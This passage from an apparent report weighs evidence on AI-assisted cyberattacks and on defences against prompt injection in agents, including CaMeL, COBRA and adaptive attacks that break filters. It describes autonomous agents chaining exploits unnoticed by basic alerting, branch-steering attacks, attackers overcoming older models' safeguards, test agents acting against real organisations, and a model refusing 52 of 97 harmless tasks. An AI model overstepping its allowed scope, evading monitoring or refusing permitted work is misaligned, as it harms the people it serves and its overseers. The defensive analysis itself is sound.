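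The usual reply is that curl was an unusually hard case. It is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. Stenberg acknowledged that the earlier tools had found more partly because they went first. Suppose a program starts with 100 flaws and an older tool finds 80 of them. A better tool that could have found those 80 and ten more will now find only ten new ones, so counting discoveries would make it look worse than the older tool.

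The curl scan was weak evidence about how Mythos Preview would do on ordinary software, which is rarely checked as thoroughly as curl. It was better evidence that a project which had already used the earlier tools would gain little from one more scan. Epoch AI went further and suggested that earlier AIs seemed to have found everything in curl that Mythos Preview would otherwise have found.

Since then, curl has come to look much less thoroughly searched. On 15 September, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner, the company's service for checking open-source software, reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts that the maintainers rated it high severity, only the third such rating since 2021, and brought forward their next release to fix it, though they thought a successful attack would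 be extremely difficult in practice. He reports that by November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. The September flaw shows that it was risky to treat one disappointing scan as a sign that little remained to find. It doesn't show that Mythos Preview had been underrated in May, because Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model the scanner uses.

In November the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. The scanner therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%) but a vulnerability in only five (11%). A vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure, but the second matters more to a maintainer deciding whether the reports need urgent work.

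The curl maintainers' rules also affect these numbers. They had recently tightened their criteria for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 might have counted a year earlier. They had also refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest, so a monthly plot of curl's reports would show a dip unrelated to attackers, models or code quality.

### AISI attacks its own platform

Trials on real systems avoid some of these problems because the testers know what they ran and what it cost. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes AISI's two-week search for weaknesses in a staging copy of its research platform. The copy was separate from the working platform and held no real data, but the two had the same configuration and therefore the same weaknesses.

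AISI assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine and wanted other researchers' data or credentials. Its staff tried three methods: asking a coding agent to review the source code, letting an autonomous agent probe the running system, and having a security researcher direct a model and approve each action.

The code review produced the most reports of high or critical flaws, but these reports were the least reliable. Many of the flaws were less serious than the model had rated them, and some were deliberate design choices. AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so code review took the most human time even though it was the easiest method to start.

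Both other methods found a serious weakness that let an ordinary user access other people's work and data. An attacker had to chain five steps to exploit it, and the engineers doubted that a routine review would have uncovered the path. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. The whole project cost under £1,000 in tokens, not counting the engineers' time.

This result supports what the cyber ranges suggested about chained attacks, this time on a network that wasn't built as a puzzle. It also partly fills a gap in the ranges, which had no working defenders. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, so a company with only that kind of system might have seen nothing. A more advanced monitoring system detected some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to assume credentials.

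The trial can't show how often attackers would succeed elsewhere, because it covered only one platform, started from inside it, and AISI reported what the models found rather than a success rate over repeated runs. The trial also didn't require staff to respond to alerts, so the advanced system's success shows that detection was possible, but not that staff would have stopped the attack in time.

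### The UK government scans its public code

The second British trial covered more organisations but gave the models a less demanding task. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used AI to search their published source code. Each team built its own tools. One team passed every result through six AI agents that checked each other's work, and another ran traditional scanners first and then had models investigate what the scanners flagged. People made the final decisions on anything important.

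The teams identified 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. The worst could have let outsiders bypass a login, see private data or run their own code. In one case, an outsider could have run code on a system that helped build a key government service. The organisations have fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The £32 figure understates the cost of discovering a new danger, because the 407 include weaknesses that staff already knew about and had guarded against in other ways, and the token bill excludes the work of checking each one. The Centre reports no comparison with the traditional scanners run alone, so the extra value of the AI is hard to measure. However, the code had passed extensive checks before publication, and government code that never faced those checks may well be worse. The Centre plans to extend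 the work to private code.

AISI found that every model it tried discovered something worth fixing, and the Centre concluded that how the teams used a model mattered more than which one they chose. This fits Epoch AI's view that models were already good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. But neither organization published a head-to-head comparison at equal cost, so their trials don't rule out a real advantage for the best models.

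Hundreds of weaknesses, some of them critical, were in public view, yet as far as the government can tell, no criminal had used them. The number of vulnerabilities is therefore a poor estimate of the number of attacks, at least while criminals have more weaknesses to choose from than time to exploit them. Cheap AI attackers could change that by exploiting more weaknesses in the same amount of time.

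### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

In the spring, the American think tank CSIS still saw a wide gap between what AI could do in a laboratory and what attackers did with it. Its *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* called fully autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" and gave the breach of nine Mexican government agencies as a more typical case. One person directed every stage of that breach, using Claude Code and ChatGPT to work much faster.

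The gap had narrowed by autumn. On 24 November, the UK NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks". These harnesses, made for red teaming, let an AI agent run much of an attack. Attackers were combining them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

The NCSC said the frameworks worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

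CrowdStrike, a security company, also described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked the model to find a way in, with hardly any further guidance. The agent found and exploited a decades-old type of flaw within 90 minutes, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). CrowdStrike's analyst said some of the models attackers used were older ones whose safeguards were easy to overcome.

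ARTEX is the most common framework in these reports, so defenders have a rare chance to compare a laboratory test with real attacks by the same tool. The Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre connected ARTEX to a version of the open model GLM 5.3 without safety restrictions. The tool took over a server running a two-month-old release of GitLab, a program for managing source code, in 35 minutes for about €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). That release had publicly known vulnerabilities, and the 35 minutes exclude the time before the tool had the version number, which it had struggled to identify. The agency tested one release of ARTEX with one model on two targets, and it described the tool's results in real attacks as mixed.

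An attack in September suggests that "not novel" has exceptions. An intruder who was probably using ARTEX exploited two previously unknown flaws in the helpdesk software of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a largely volunteer group that warns organisations about security flaws, and broke into its systems. The intruder might already have known about the flaws, so the attack doesn't prove that ARTEX found them. But it is a reason to read the British agency's statement as a description of the incidents it had seen, rather than a limit on what attackers can do with these tools.

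AISI's platform trial had shown that good monitoring could detect an AI attacker. In the Dutch case, the group's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the break-in, but a volunteer first looked at it more than seven hours later. The group contained the intruder late the following evening, after the attacker had been inside for more than a day.

### Attackers' mistakes

Selena Larson of the email-security company Proofpoint is much less alarmed. In a talk on 11 November, reported by Coker (2026) in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, Larson called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense". Proofpoint often sees AI-written malware that doesn't work. One established criminal group's phishing emails got worse after it adopted AI, with subject lines that don't match the message and sometimes no message at all. In another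 case, attackers gave AI the notes published with patches for a chain of browser flaws and had it write an exploit. The exploit often didn't work as intended, and it was noisy enough for defenders to spot easily.

These examples are a useful correction to cyber-range results, because testers pick a capable model and configure it properly, while criminals often do neither. Larson's conclusion overlaps with the NCSC's more than its tone suggests, since both say that AI makes familiar attacks faster and that the defences remain the same.

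By contrast, CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditional ones. Both findings could be right, because a careless group can produce worse emails with AI than it used to write by hand, while a competent one produces better emails and more of them. Neither finding measures the average effect across all criminals, which defenders would need to predict next year's losses.

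### Biases in incident data

Defenders know only about the attacks that somebody detected, and clumsy attacks are easier to detect. Suppose criminals carry out 100 AI-assisted attacks, 50 sloppy and 50 competent. If defenders detect and recognize 80% of the sloppy attacks but only 10% of the competent ones, they will see 40 sloppy attacks and five competent ones. Nearly nine in ten of the attacks in their records will look amateurish, although the true share is half. These figures are invented, but the effect could partly explain both Proofpoint's examples and the NCSC's remark about noise. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* that, according to Amazon executives, attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognizable traces.

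Defenders must then decide whether an attack involved AI, and they usually have to infer it from what the attacker left behind. In the Dutch break-in, the intruder had created an account with "artex" in its name and left files numbered the way ARTEX numbers its jobs. Few attackers will leave such clear evidence. People had copied ARTEX more than 12,000 times before its developer withdrew the source code in October, and versions circulate under other names. Johnson reports that attackers increasingly have custom software written for each target, which removes the patterns analysts use to link attacks to tools and groups.

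The recorded number of AI-enabled attacks can rise because investigators get better at recognizing them. If investigators identified AI use in 20% of the relevant cases in August and 40% in October because they had learned what ARTEX looks like, the recorded number would double even if the true number stayed the same. Better recognition probably doesn't fully explain the rise the NCSC reported, because several agencies and companies saw something similar and the tool itself was new, but it is a good reason not to derive a growth rate from "a marked rise".

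Definitions also make attack statistics hard to interpret. CSIS quotes CrowdStrike's figure of an 89% increase from 2024 to 2025 in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", which classifies attacks by who carried them out. If a gang that carries out 50 break-ins a year starts using a chatbot to translate its ransom notes, all 50 could count towards the increase even though the gang didn't use AI to get in. CSIS notes that most of the attacks used existing methods.

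Vendors also have an interest in whether AI attacks seem to require new defences. A company selling a new product against AI attackers gains if customers think the old defences have failed, and a company selling the old defences gains if they think nothing has changed. AI developers benefit when their models look powerful. A government agency may prefer to warn too early, since people will blame it more for a missed threat than for a false alarm. Evidence is most convincing when it runs against its source's interest, or when sources with opposite interests agree. CrowdStrike and Proofpoint, which both sell security, disagree about how alarming AI attackers are but agree that the attacks mostly exploit familiar weaknesses.

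### How far tests and incidents agree

As of late 2026, tests and real incidents both show that AI agents can find and exploit known weaknesses quickly, cheaply and with little human direction. There is weaker evidence from both that the agents tend to be noisy, including Irregular's low score for GPT-6 Astra on evading detection, AISI's monitoring results and the NCSC's incident reports.

Tests and real attacks differ in how strong a defence AI attackers have beaten. In AISI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra repeatedly took over a network with careful security controls, while most reported attacks exploited old, unpatched weaknesses. These findings are largely compatible, because criminals mostly lacked access to the newest models without safeguards, and a criminal who can get in through an unpatched server has no reason to attempt anything harder. The NCSC said that the attacks it had seen so far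 were not novel, and only a week later warned of a step change in what the best AI models could do.

Field evidence also arrives late. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that in early November officials could point to a surge in vulnerabilities that companies were finding and fixing, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The two findings are based on different measures and may both be true, but a defender who had waited for official confirmation would have been more than two months behind the attackers.

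When a test shows that an attack is possible but nobody has reported a real case, the defender should ask how likely a report would be if criminals were already using it. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 50% chance that they are. If there is a 90% chance that someone would have reported such use by now, the lack of reports should lower the bank's estimate to about 9%. If that chance is only 30%, because the attack is hard to notice or victims keep quiet, the estimate should fall only to about 41%. A lack of reports is therefore fairly reassuring for an easily noticed attack such as defacing websites, but not for the quiet theft of data.

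The reverse conflict, where a model fails a test but criminals succeed with something similar, is easier to resolve because a confirmed attack proves that the method can work. The model probably had too little time, a poor harness or an unrepresentative target in the test. The defender should still check that AI was responsible for the attack.

Field evidence should normally carry more weight in estimating how often attacks happen now, because tests don't measure how many criminals will try. Tests are the better guide to what attackers could do a year from now, since today's incidents mostly reflect older models. A defender choosing between the two should therefore consider how long a protection takes to put in place. Incident reports may be enough for a filter that takes an afternoon to install, but a network that takes two years to rebuild will face attackers who are not yet in any records.

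The refund company can also improve its own field evidence. It can't learn much about the frauds its staff missed from the three they caught, so it could pick 300 of last year's paid refunds at random and investigate each one thoroughly. If all 300 are proper, the 3/n rule puts the share of improper refunds below about 1%. Among 6,000 paid refunds, there could still be as many as 60 frauds, twenty times the number the staff caught.

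## What a result justifies changing

Suppose the refund company has an attack success rate (ASR) that its engineers trust and must decide how to respond. Correcting how the assistant handles one kind of email might take a morning, while rebuilding the whole system might take a year. The same result could be ample evidence for making the correction but far too little for starting the rebuild.

### How much evidence a decision needs

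Let B be what the company gains from a change that turns out to be right, and C what it loses from one that turns out to be wrong. If p is the probability that the change is right, making it pays on average when pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (B + C).

The figures below are invented.

| Decision | Gain if right, B | Loss if wrong, C | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a verified flaw | £20,000 | £500 | 2.4% |
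| Use a mail filter for a year | £15,000 | £5,000 | 25% |
| Redesign the assistant | £300,000 | £200,000 | 40% |
| Stop having staff approve large refunds | £10,000 | £490,000 | 98% |

One verified attack is more than enough to justify the repair. Removing the approvals, in the last row, requires the most evidence because the company would save a little staff time if they were useless and could lose a large sum if they weren't. The formula gives every pound equal weight, so a company that a single large loss could bankrupt should demand more evidence than the table indicates before removing a protection.

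A change that is easy to reverse needs less evidence. If the company can try the filter for a week and then switch it off, it risks only about £100, and the probability needed to justify the trial falls below 1%. The company can't try a redesign this way, although a pilot with one group of customers comes close.

Waiting for more evidence also costs money. Suppose a three-week test with an adaptive attacker costs £5,000 and the company loses £500 a week to fraud during the test. Spending £6,500 is reasonable before a decision that could waste £200,000, but it is 13 times the cost of a needless £500 repair. More testing is also pointless if no likely result would change the decision. The company can often reduce its losses during the test with a temporary limit, such as having staff approve every refund above £50.

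### A filter that also blocks honest customers

Attack experiments measure a filter's benefits much more often than its drawbacks. In this invented example, a filter cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 5% in tests and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions. The system handles a million legitimate actions and 100 attacks a year, counting each fraudster's whole campaign as one attack.

The filter reduces successful attacks from 40 to 5 but blocks 10,000 legitimate actions, or about 286 for each of the 35 attacks it stops. If attackers adapt and their success rate climbs back to 38%, the filter stops only two attacks and still blocks as many legitimate actions.

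Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of harm costs. If each wrongly blocked action costs £2 in staff time, the filter's false alarms cost £20,000 a year.

| Cost of one successful attack | Saved if the filter stops 35 | Saved if it stops 2 | Worth £20,000 in false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | £7,000 | £400 | No |
| £1,000 | £35,000 | £2,000 | Only if attackers don't adapt |
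| £20,000 | £700,000 | £40,000 | Yes |

The company needs to know how well attackers adapt only in the middle row. There the filter has to stop at least 20 attacks to pay for itself, so it is worth having as long as the ASR stays below 20%. If the 5% came from 100 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%, well under that limit. Running another thousand trials with the same fixed emails would therefore waste money. The company should pay for an adaptive attack instead, since that could push the rate above 20%.

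The cost of a false alarm matters just as much. If annoying a blocked customer costs the company £10 on average, the yearly cost of false alarms rises to £100,000. Even if a successful attack costs £20,000, the filter then has to stop at least five attacks a year to cover that cost, but it stops two when attackers adapt.

Sending suspicious actions to a reviewer instead of blocking them disrupts customers less, but fewer than one in a hundred of the actions reviewed would be attacks. After approving a long run of harmless requests, the reviewer may well approve an attack without reading it.

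The company can easily measure its false-alarm rate, since this needs no attacker. It can run last year's 10,000 refund emails through the filter and have someone read the ones it flags. Published tests are less helpful. *Heads of Security* (2026) notes that WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, by itself measures only whether the attack succeeds. Designers who want to know how their defence affects ordinary work have to test that separately.

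*LivePI* (2026), for example, did both. It reran its attacks with a two-layer defence switched on, then had the protected agent do 123 ordinary tasks, and found that the defence added little friction. But even if a defence spoils none of 123 tasks, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on its rate of spoiled tasks at about 2.4%. In the invented example, a false-alarm rate of 2.4% would mean 24,000 blocked actions. A test of this size can reveal a defence that ruins normal work, but it is too small to show whether a low false-alarm rate is tolerable.

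Models can also refuse legitimate work without any added defence. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a test environment built around prompt injection. They suspect that the model associated the environment with attacks and became cautious. If so, the refusals are weak evidence of how it would treat real customers. This is another reason a company's own emails are a better test.

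### Fitting a defence to the test

Suppose the engineers train a filter on the 40 emails that extracted refunds, then send the same 40 again, and none succeeds. The filter may have learned to recognize fraud more generally or only those 40 emails.

Machine-learning researchers guard against this by keeping some of their data out of training. For attacks, the engineers should hold back whole methods rather than a random quarter of the emails, because many successful attacks are variations on one template and the filter will have seen close variants of every email in a random quarter. For example, they could train the filter on forged receipts and threats of legal action, then test it on emails that impersonate a manager. Then they should let an attacker adapt to the finished filter, since defences with near-perfect scores on fixed attacks have collapsed against attackers who adapted.

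*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested a recent model on a selection of existing prompt-injection cases, with several defences and with none, and no attack succeeded in any configuration. It then used a taxonomy of attacks to generate new cases. The ASR on these was 17.5% with no defence, 7.5% with either of two filters and 20% with MELON, the hidden-check defence that Nasr and colleagues also broke. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only about 40 cases, so the difference between MELON and no defence could be a single successful attack. Still, anyone who had tested only the old cases would have concluded that the defences were all equally good and that none was needed.

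Designers can fit a defence to a test's legitimate tasks as well as to its attacks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only 6 of the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, the most widely used benchmark for agent defences, require the agent to change its plan. AgentDojo's web pages and documents also rarely contain helpful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying. A defence can therefore score well by making the agent ignore every instruction in those pages and documents and always keep to its first plan.

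Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that require replanning and contain helpful instructions, and combined them with attacks to make 560 test cases. Almost all of the ten defences they tried either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. PIGuard, one of the better filters in the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, often mistook helpful instructions for attacks, and the agent using it completed almost none of its tasks. A company that had bought PIGuard for its attack results might have ended up with an assistant that was safe because it did almost no work.

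### Dropping other protections after a good score

Companies are also tempted to remove protections that seem redundant after a good test result. Suppose the filter lets 5% of attacks through and the staff who approve refunds catch 80% of those, so 1% succeed overall. If the company dismisses the staff because the filter "stops 95% of attacks", the success rate rises to 5%. If attackers later adapt and get 38% of attacks past the filter, all of those succeed, whereas the staff would have kept the overall rate to 7.6%.

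Approvals also catch problems that the filter isn't designed to detect, such as a dishonest employee. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an AI agent into seven layers, including the model, its memory and its tools, and argues that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. For instance, a mail filter won't detect false information that someone planted in the assistant's memory by another route.

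Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. A perfect score on existing benchmarks is therefore no reason to stop checking an agent's memory. Chu classified the papers alone, so the survey's exact counts are uncertain, but the gap is too large for a few misclassified papers to close.

To justify removing a protection, testers have to attack the system without it. The company should also look at what the protection has caught in real use. If staff have rejected 30 refunds in the past year and 12 were frauds that the filter had passed, the approvals aren't redundant. If staff rejected none, that is some evidence for dropping the approvals, though fraudsters may have stayed away because they knew a person was checking.

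### Limiting what a successful attack can reach

When engineers patch one attack at a time, the attacker can look for another. Engineers can instead restrict what the model can do, accepting that some attacks will fool it.

Suppose 40 of 100 attacks on a company's refund assistant succeed and each takes £500, so the company loses £20,000. A filter that cuts the ASR to 5% reduces the loss to £2,500, but if attackers adapt and reach 38%, the loss rises to £19,000. Suppose the company instead changes the payment system so that the assistant can only refund the price of a real order, £30 on average, to the card that paid for it. Even if all 100 attacks succeed, the loss is £3,000, and a thief gains little by sending money to someone else's card. If 40 still succeed, the loss is £1,200, but a test that counts any improper refund as a success would give the same 40% ASR as before the change and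 would not show the smaller loss.

CaMeL applies this idea to AI agents in general. Researchers led by Edoardo Debenedetti, at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It expresses security policies as limits on the agent's actions, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) puts it, and doesn't rely solely on the model to resist hostile instructions. CaMeL splits the agent's work between two language models:

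1. A privileged model sees only the trusted request, such as "process this customer's refund email", and writes a short program listing the steps. It never sees the email.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and extracts what the program asks for, such as an order number. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. It might, for example, refuse to send money to an account number that came from an email.

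In CaMeL, an email containing an instruction to forward the customer database has no effect on the plan, because the model that writes the plan never receives the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the design treats the language model as a black box, so it also works with models whose weights are secret. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of the tasks.

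Later evaluations mostly confirm the security result but cast doubt on the claim about ordinary work. On the newly generated cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of its tasks. A filter called PromptArmor allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. With about 40 cases, the security difference could be one successful attack versus three, but the difference in completed tasks is far too large to be chance. Li and colleagues also found severe losses on tasks that require replanning, which is hard for a system that writes its plan before reading anything.

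A defense's test results can depend heavily on its settings. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the agent used the model MiMo-v2.5. A supplier could truthfully quote the security figure with checks on and the task-completion figure with checks off, so a buyer should ask for both figures from the setting it intends to use.

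Peters-Gill and colleagues tested systems in which one agent delegates work to others and each agent uses CaMeL with no extra policies. On 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. A company that rejected CaMeL in 2025 because it interfered with too much work might reasonably try it again with a newer model.

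The attack results show why a company can't judge a design like CaMeL by attack success rate alone. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. But none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test couldn't detect any benefit on that model. The argument for CaMeL is that its limits hold however persuasive the attack is, so the useful job for testers is to look for places where those limits don't apply.

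Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of agents that pass work to each other. They fixed this by changing how the agents pass messages, after which no attack in their benchmark succeeded.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents need plans with several branches because nobody knows in advance what the screen will show. An attacker can use misleading content to push the agent towards a harmful branch that the plan already allows. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* that such attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against the adapted design and 90.5% against an ordinary agent. Their design, COBRA, which also restricts what each branch may do, reduced the success rate to zero and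 kept 97% of the agent's usefulness. They tested it on a benchmark they built, so other teams still need to attack COBRA.

Refunds have a similar problem. Whether a customer deserves one depends partly on what their email says, and separating the plan from the data won't reveal that a customer is lying about a missing parcel. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls tasks that must act on untrusted content the deepest open problem for these designs. The current answer is to ask a person to approve the action, which brings back the problem of tired approvers. The paper also points out that restricting actions doesn't stop someone from reading and believing a misleading summary.

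For the refund company, the evidence supports adding the simple payment limit now, because it costs little and its benefit doesn't depend on any measured attack success rate. A full CaMeL-style redesign would first need a pilot on the company's own emails, because its effect on ordinary work has varied widely between tests.

### The case for acting early

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC called for prompt action. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC said that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. The NCSC considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet basic government-backed standards. It expected open models to reach a similar level during 2027.

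The agency set three priorities. Organisations should start with systems connected to the internet, disconnecting any that don't need to be online and patching the rest "within hours (rather than days)". They should replace or remove old systems that nobody can patch or monitor, and until then assume that intruders may already be inside. Across the rest of the network, they should use passkeys or multi-factor authentication, test their backups and practise responding to incidents.

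Most of these changes need little evidence under the formula above. A company that disconnects a forgotten server can reconnect it the same afternoon if somebody turns out to need it. Replacing an old system is expensive and slow, but that is also a reason to start planning before criminals have the new models.

Zero Energy is weak evidence for prioritising internet-facing systems, because the models could skip some of the outer defences. Real attacks in the autumn are better evidence, since many of them exploited old weaknesses in exposed servers. The NCSC also cautioned that the test result was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and said that such attacks would probably be detectable.

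Some researchers want defenders to go further and train their own AI attackers. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents make tailored attacks cheap enough to use on ordinary targets. They also argue that defenders can't predict attacks on this scale without running similar ones themselves in controlled conditions.

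They propose to keep the trained attackers inside audited cyber ranges, release the more capable ones only in stages, and use what the attackers find to build patches, regression tests and separate AI agents that can only defend. They also answer the objection that criminals may never adopt AI agents on a large scale because the agents are unreliable, pointing out that criminals used early phishing kits even though those were unreliable too.

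Events since February have supported this part of the paper's argument. The best CyberGym score it listed was 28.9%, and GLM-5.3 later scored around 80%. By the autumn, attackers were also using agents widely. But keeping trained attackers in controlled environments, as the paper proposes, now looks harder, because agents in tests at AISI and OpenAI acted against real organisations in July. A defence trained against one AI attacker may also work mainly against that attacker, so the company would still need to test it with others.

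### The case for restraint

Hurried repairs can cause damage. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to urgent patching of flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI hadn't caused its own. Only the NSA outage is therefore known to support the argument for restraint, and one case can't show how often patches go wrong. But the NSA has far more security expertise than a refund company has.

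Such accidents become more likely as the number of patches grows. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) urged organisations to get ready for a surge of repairs to old software. Martin reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. If one patch in a thousand causes a serious fault, a company that installs three patches a year can ignore the risk, but one that installs 3,000 should expect about three such faults a year.

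Whether to test a patch before installing it depends mainly on how exposed the system is. Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs £100,000, and a day of testing would catch the fault. Skipping the test costs £2,000 on average. If a server faces the internet and the day's delay carries a 0.5% chance of a £1 million break-in, waiting costs £5,000 on average, and the company should patch at once. For an internal machine with a 0.01% chance of the same break-in, waiting costs £100, and the company should test first. The company can also reduce both risks by installing the patch on a few machines and watching them for an hour before continuing.

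*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate of patching. When AI-assisted attacks did increase, the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

That view is a strong argument against buying a new product or redesigning a network merely because the attacker might be an AI. AISI gave similar advice after testing Mythos Preview in April, stressing regular updates, access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. But patching promptly is part of established practice, so this evidence doesn't justify leaving servers unpatched.

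The two sides therefore disagree more about how quickly and widely to act than about what to do. The case for acting quickly is strongest for exposed systems and for changes that are easy to undo. Restraint makes more sense for internal systems with good monitoring and for expensive projects justified mainly by a single test.

### A graded scheme

The scheme below combines the checks described so far and is not an established standard. Each decision needs more evidence than the one above it, though the order assumes typical expense and disruption. An otherwise small repair that would shut down a hospital's records needs as much evidence as a redesign.

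| Decision | Evidence needed before acting | What to test afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a verified flaw | One verified success that the testers can repeat | The same attack, reworded versions of it, and ordinary work |
| Impose a temporary limit | A plausible route to serious harm, and a rough idea of who will be inconvenienced | Whether the limit works, and whether it is still needed on a fixed date |
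| Add a filter | An adaptive attack with and without the filter, a judge with known error rates, and a false-alarm rate from real traffic | New attacks on the live settings, and a sample of what the filter blocks |
| Redesign a system | Successes by several methods against a realistic target, or a clear trend in attackers' abilities, plus a pilot on the company's own work | Attacks aimed at whatever the design doesn't promise to protect |
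| Remove a protection | Adaptive attacks by at least two different methods with the protection off, and a review of what it has caught in real use | The same attacks after a partial removal, with a quick way to restore the protection |

A company that can't afford every check should choose a decision further up the table instead of making its original decision on weaker evidence. For example, if it can't pay for an adaptive attack on a filter, it can cap refunds at £50 for a month, which limits its losses whether or not attackers adapt.

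### Retesting after the change

Once engineers install a filter or a repair, the old attack success rate no longer describes the system. They should rerun the old attacks to check that the defence works, and keep them as a regression test in case a later update undoes it. An attacker should also make a fresh attempt against the new defence, with at least as large a budget as before.

The retest can be small if the company knows what ASR would change its decision. The filter in the middle row of the earlier table was worth its cost as long as the ASR stayed below 20%. If 14 independent adaptive campaigns all fail, the true ASR is probably below 20%, because a system with that rate would withstand all 14 only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). Showing that the ASR was below 1% would take about 300 failed campaigns and wouldn't change the decision.

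The company should also remeasure false alarms, since engineers often make a filter stricter after an attack gets through. If the new version blocks 2% of legitimate actions instead of 1%, the yearly cost of false alarms doubles to £40,000. Even if the filter stopped all 40 successful attacks, at £1,000 each, it would then only break even, so the company should switch it off or make it less strict.
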